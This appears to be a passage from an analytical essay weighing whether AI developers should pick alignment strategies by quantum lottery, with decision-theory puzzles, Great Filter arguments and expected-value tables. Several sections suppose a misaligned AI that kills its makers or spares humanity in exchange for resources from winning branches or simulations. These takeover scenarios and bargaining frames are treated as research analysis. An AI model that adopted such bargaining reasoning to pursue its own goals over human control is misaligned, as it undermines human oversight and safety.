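If q is below about 10⁻⁸, the survivors could not make the payment even with everything they had. At that threshold, L would still have to be almost a ten-millionth of R for the lottery to be worth accepting, which is far more than one planet is worth to someone who values all planets equally. Such a person should therefore reject the lottery at every q large enough for the survivors to make the payment.

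Less favorable assumptions raise the threshold for everyone. If the two strategies share the obstacle in the earlier example, the alternative works and the other fails in only 1.7% of cases, so L must be at least 2.4% of R. If the strategies are independent but the payment has only a 10% chance of working, L must be about 9% of R. If ordinary quantum noise would already produce enough aligned branches to fund the payment, the lottery saves no additional lives.

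The payment also changes the temptation to abandon the alternative after drawing it. Developers who draw the alternative and obey survive if either strategy works, since they can benefit from a payment too. If they all switch back, nobody tries the alternative, and everyone's chance of survival falls from 55% to 50%. Obeying therefore improves their own chance of survival, but it lowers their chance of controlling their own universe from 50% to 10%. If they consider only their own branch, they should obey only if L is more than eight times R. Anyone who puts L between 0.8% of R and eight times R would agree to the lottery beforehand but want to back out after drawing the alternative, unless they still counted the lives of people in the other 99.9% of branches.

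## Whether randomizing is wise if there is only one world

If each quantum measurement has only one result, a quantum draw is an ordinary lottery. Developers draw a number, follow one strategy, and either get aligned AI or don't. If they fail, there is no other branch with survivors who could offer the AI something in exchange for sparing anyone.

In the running example, the preferred strategy has a 50% chance of working, the alternative has a 10% chance, and the reserve probability, q, is 0.001. If there is only one world, the average success weight of 0.4996 is humanity's overall chance of success, and the 5-point gain in the chance that some branches are aligned disappears. When only the alternative works, humanity benefits only if the draw selects it, and the 0.4996 already includes that possibility.

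Someone who maximizes expected value therefore never gains by mixing in a worse option, however small q is. Valuing the first aligned branches more than later ones doesn't justify randomizing either, because if there is only one world, all the weight is in one outcome.

This reasoning assumes that how people choose a strategy does not affect its chance of working. The best-known argument for randomizing in a single world comes from a puzzle where that assumption is false.

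### Death in Damascus

In a puzzle that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. But Death, who is never wrong, has already predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed later added a coin whose toss not even Death can predict. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), the man values his life at $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Choosing a city himself is worth nothing, because he is sure to die. Letting the coin choose gives him a 50% chance of survival, which is worth $499 after he pays for the coin. A pseudorandom generator would not help if Death could work out its output in advance, so a quantum device can be useful here even if there is only one world.

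Causal decision theory, by contrast, implies that the man should not buy the coin, because Death has already decided where to wait and the coin cannot change that. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he should expect a 50% chance of survival wherever he goes, so the coin is not worth the dollar. Soares and Levinstein consider this a serious flaw in the theory, since a man who follows it always dies.

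The blog post *Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory and points out that the coin helps only if Death can predict the man's own decision but not the toss. If Death can predict both, the coin is useless, and if Death can predict neither, the man can leave the matter to his own indecision and pay nothing. The post also considers a case where the man loses both arms if he uses the coin. Once he is confident that he will use it, he can no longer expect Death's prediction to match where he ends up, so he seems to have the same chance of surviving if he goes straight to Aleppo and keeps his arms. But if he decides to do that, Death will be in Aleppo. The post concludes that perhaps no choice is fully rational here, although randomizing is the least bad by the post's own measure.

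### If every civilization like ours has failed

In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman argued that humanity may be in a similar position to the man in Damascus, even though nobody has predicted which alignment strategy developers will choose. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, although the universe is very large and old. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. One possible explanation is a Great Filter, an obstacle that stops almost all life from spreading through space. If much of the filter lies ahead of us, almost every civilization at our stage fails. In that case, others like us have probably tried whatever we are about to try, so our adopting a strategy is evidence that it will not work.

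The evidence could be strong, because if 100 civilizations adopted a strategy that saves one in ten, the chance that all of them would fail is only about 1 in 38,000. Shulman allowed an exception for a strategy that had become possible only through a "bizarre fluke", because few others would have had the chance to try it. Knowing about the Great Filter is too common to count as such a fluke. Shulman did not recommend choosing at random.

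Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, recommend randomizing as a last resort, which they call "plan D". They argue that we can be doomed even without a perfect predictor, because if we are typical, we will make the same mistake as other civilizations. They suggest choosing at random which technologies to give up, such as nanotechnology or synthetic biology, or whether to develop quickly or slowly. Humanity would make the choice once, using a quantum random number generator so that no interest group could influence it, and everyone would have to follow the result.

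They also estimate the chance of success. If 100 civilizations had reached our stage and random strategies saved one in ten, we should see about ten survivors. We see none, so the chance can be only about 1/N, where N is the number of civilizations that have died. For 100 dead civilizations, they recommend about seven random choices between two options, which give 128 possible combinations, and expect at best a 0.01 chance of survival. They consider this better than following a plan that has killed everyone else.

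But the limit of 1/N applies only if earlier civilizations also randomized. If they did not, we can learn little from their failure about how well randomizing works. If all 100 did and each had a 1 in 128 chance of surviving, there was a 46% chance that none would survive, so it would be unsurprising to see no other civilizations. Turchin and Yampolskiy recognize that randomizing could then itself be the filter, because civilizations might destroy themselves by giving up technologies they needed.

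One proposed answer is a meta-random strategy. A first coin toss decides whether to randomize, and on tails the civilization follows the plan that looks best. About half of all civilizations would then avoid the random strategy, which protects the group if randomizing turns out to be a mistake. But a single civilization gets no better odds than it would from the better of the two policies. If the best-looking plan has a 5% chance of working and the random one has a 1% chance, the meta-random strategy has a 3% chance.

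Vladimir Slepnev raised another objection in comments on the forum version of *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. In his example, students taking an exam must guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of. If a student knows that an equally clever student has already failed, that other student probably said "apple", so the first should say something else. After N failures, a student should give the (N+1)th most likely answer, which doesn't require a random draw.

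Slepnev then found an exception for students who don't know how many went before them. Suppose the fruit is an apple with 60% probability and a pear with 40%. Two students think alike, neither knows who is first, and the second takes the exam only if the first fails. If both always say "apple", there is a 60% chance that one of them passes. If each says "apple" with 60% probability and "pear" otherwise, the chance rises to 76%. But if they knew their places, the first could say "apple" and the second "pear", and one of them would certainly pass.

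Turchin and Yampolskiy think civilizations are like the students who don't know their place in the order. They add that the age of the universe might give a clue to it, in which case choosing an unusual strategy would be better than choosing at random. They also quote Miller and Felton, who suggest using knowledge that earlier civilizations could not have had. For instance, if nobody could have detected dark energy a billion years ago, no civilization of that time could have tried a strategy based on it.

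The argument for randomizing also requires great confidence that the filter lies ahead. We may instead see no other civilizations because they are extremely rare. Suppose our best plan has a 50% chance of working if civilizations are rare and no chance if the filter lies ahead, while seven random choices give a 1 in 128 chance in both cases. Randomizing is then better only if we are more than 98.4% sure that the filter lies ahead.

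The argument is even harder to apply to AI alignment. A misaligned AI that killed its makers could still spread through space, so it would not explain why we see no sign of aliens. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore treat AI separately from the technologies they would consider giving up. The lack of visible aliens is not evidence that the most promising alignment strategies have failed elsewhere, and it gives developers no reason to choose among them at random.

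### When only a large success is enough

A commenter on Sempere's post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a different reason to take chances. Suppose, as in the example, that saving the world requires 500 units of progress, and we expect only 100. Raising this to a guaranteed 200 would still not save the world, so we might prefer a plan with a wider range of possible results.

The chance of an exceptionally good result can depend heavily on how widely the possible results are spread. Suppose progress follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation, which measures that spread, of 100. The chance of reaching 500 is then about 1 in 32,000. Raising the average to 200 increases it to about 1 in 740, while doubling the standard deviation instead increases it to about 1 in 44. Even a plan with an average of zero has a chance of about 1 in 160 if its standard deviation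 is 200.

The argument favors uncertainty within a plan, such as ambitious research that will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly. This needs no quantum device, and choosing between plans at random only makes things worse. If a risky plan has a 1% chance of success and a safe plan has none, tossing a fair coin to choose between them lowers the chance to 0.5%.

A lottery can help when several people each have too little money to reach a threshold. Suppose four donors have $250,000 each and favor different organizations, each of which needs $1 million to start a project. If the donors give separately, no project starts. If they pool their money and draw lots to decide who directs it, one project is certain to start, and each donor has a 1 in 4 chance of funding their favorite. Any fair lottery that nobody can rig would work.

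### Choosing between equally good options

If two strategies each have a 50% chance of working, any lottery between them also has a 50% chance. The only drawback of a draw is the trouble of organizing it, and the only benefit is that a public draw may help people who disagree to accept the result. Gibbard notes in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* that, by expected-utility reasoning, if a lottery over several moves is rational, so is each of those moves and any other lottery among them. It is therefore rational to randomize between tied strategies, but no more rational than choosing one.

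Sempere recommended quantum draws mainly for near-ties and wrote that the proposal would be "totally useless" if many-worlds were false, but accepted that risk because the possible loss seemed limited. If the options are exactly tied, choosing between them at random does no harm even if there is only one world.

Strategies may look equal only because nobody has studied them enough. If a test could show that one has a 70% chance of working and the other 30%, developers who wait for the result can choose the better one, while those who toss a coin first have a 50% chance of success on average. If people undervalue change, as Steven Levitt's coin-toss study suggests, recognizing that bias would help more than a lottery.

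### Trading with worlds that do not exist

A commenter on *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* wrote that the idea "doesn't actually require modal realism" (the view that other possible worlds are real) to work in decision theory. The commenter did not explain how, but one possible answer is updateless decision theory, under which an agent should stick to the plan that looked best before the draw.

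Let W now be the probability that humans get aligned AI. As before, a misaligned AI gives up a fraction c of its resources to spare people, and humans who win spend a fraction f of theirs on its goals. Before the draw, the AI can expect to gain on average if fW is greater than c(1 − W), the same condition as in many-worlds. If this holds, an updateless AI that wins would spare people in return for the resources humans would have spent on its goals if they had won, even though humans who won do not exist.

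Humans who won would also have to give what they had promised, even though doing so would save nobody. If both sides could be trusted to keep the bargain, the lottery in the running example would raise humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 55% in the only world there is. An AI that cared a tenth as much about merely possible worlds as about the actual one would require humans to promise ten times as much.

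A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging shows why someone might want to reason this way. A predictor asks you for $100 after a coin toss, whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who ignores what did not happen refuses to pay and gets nothing, while someone who takes it into account pays and gains $9,900 either way. But an AI that has won is in a worse position than this player, because it gives something up and never receives the payment.

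The commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* who cares only about what is real rejected the usual argument for honoring deals with nonexistent worlds. That argument assumes that a rational person's plans should stay consistent over time, and the commenter saw no independent reason to accept this. Another commenter replied that someone with this view should find it puzzling that they ever want to bind their future self, since their future self knows more about which world is real.

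The first commenter answered that the two selves have different incentives. In the commenter's example, a driver will rescue a traveler stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveler will pay once they reach town. The traveler wants to be someone who will pay while still in the desert, but would be better off keeping the money once at the cash machine.

Humans are in a similar position to the traveler, because they exist before the draw and can want to commit themselves. An AI trained after the draw never had a chance to benefit from making a deal before it. To honor the deal, the AI would have to give up resources because of a plan it might have made if it had existed earlier. Someone who cares only about the actual world has no reason to do this.

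Matolcsi's simulations could still work, because they do not require other branches, but the probability an AI should assign to being in one is disputable. Suppose humans had a 0.1% chance of winning and would then run 100 simulations. An AI that gives each simulated copy the same weight as a real one would estimate a 9% chance that it is in a simulation, as before. An AI that considers only who probably won in the real world would estimate 0.1%, however many simulations there were, and would want more than 999 planets for sparing Earth. The human winners would also have less reason to run the simulations, because there would be no people in other branches to save.

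### When many-worlds is only a possibility

People do not have to be certain about many-worlds to decide whether to randomize. Let p be their credence that it is true, B the benefit of randomizing if it is, and C the cost, which they pay in either case. Randomizing is worthwhile on average only if

pB > C

This rule does not give many-worlds extra importance for containing more copies of people. Branch weights add up to 1, so the total stakes are the same as in a single world.

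The user goedelpilled, who proposed quantum seeds as a form of insurance, gave many-worlds a 5% probability. At that probability, randomizing is worthwhile only if its benefit under many-worlds is more than 20 times its cost. A single quantum number for a training run costs about half a cent, so the benefit has to be worth more than 10 cents. If an engineer's time adds $10,000, the benefit has to be worth about $200,000. For someone who values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, raising everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 40 billion would be worth that much.

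However, the low price does not show that randomizing has any benefit. If every seed produces an AI with the same goals, B is zero. For people who add up value by branch weight, B is also zero unless the extra variety helps fund a cross-branch payment. Without such a payment, they should not spend even half a cent on randomizing.

Quantum seeds could also do harm that far outweighs the price of the number. If complacency about them reduced humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, 8,000 lives would be lost on average. To make up for that at a 5% credence in many-worlds, the seeds would have to save more than 160,000 lives on average if many-worlds is true. Likewise, a company that spent $5 million a day on a fresh quantum number for each of a billion chatbot answers would need a benefit worth more than $100 million a day if many-worlds is true.

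The main drawback of a strategic lottery is that it may select a strategy that is less likely to succeed. In the running example, the lottery saves 400 million lives on average if many-worlds is true and the cross-branch payment works. Otherwise it loses about 3.2 million. It breaks even when the chance that both conditions hold is about 0.8%. Someone with a 5% credence in many-worlds should expect the lottery to save lives only if they think the payment has at least a 16% chance of working. Without a payment, even someone who values aligned branches at the square root of their weight would need a credence in many-worlds of about 23% to accept this lottery.

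The lottery also reduces humanity's chance of controlling its own future, even when the payment works. As before, L is the value of sparing everyone now alive and leaving them Earth, and R is the value of everything else in an aligned future. The table assumes a reserve probability of 0.001.

| Chance that many-worlds is true and the payment works | Average change in lives saved | Smallest L that justifies the lottery |
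|---|---|---|
| 100% | +400 million | 0.8% of R |
| 5% | +17 million | 19% of R |
| 1% | +0.8 million | 3.8 times R |
| 0.5% | −1.2 million | None |
| 0% | −3.2 million | None |

Lowering q reduces the loss. If q is 10⁻⁵, the lottery saves lives on average as long as the chance that both conditions hold is above about 0.008%. But survivors would then have to give up 0.1% of their universe for the payment instead of 0.001%, which they might be less willing to do. Lowering q also does not reduce the work and expense of preparing for the alternative, which developers bear even if the draw never selects it. They rarely lose anything by replacing one seed with another, but preparing an alternative strategy may require a separate team and computing budget, and a shared lottery over a pause requires an agreement with their rivals.
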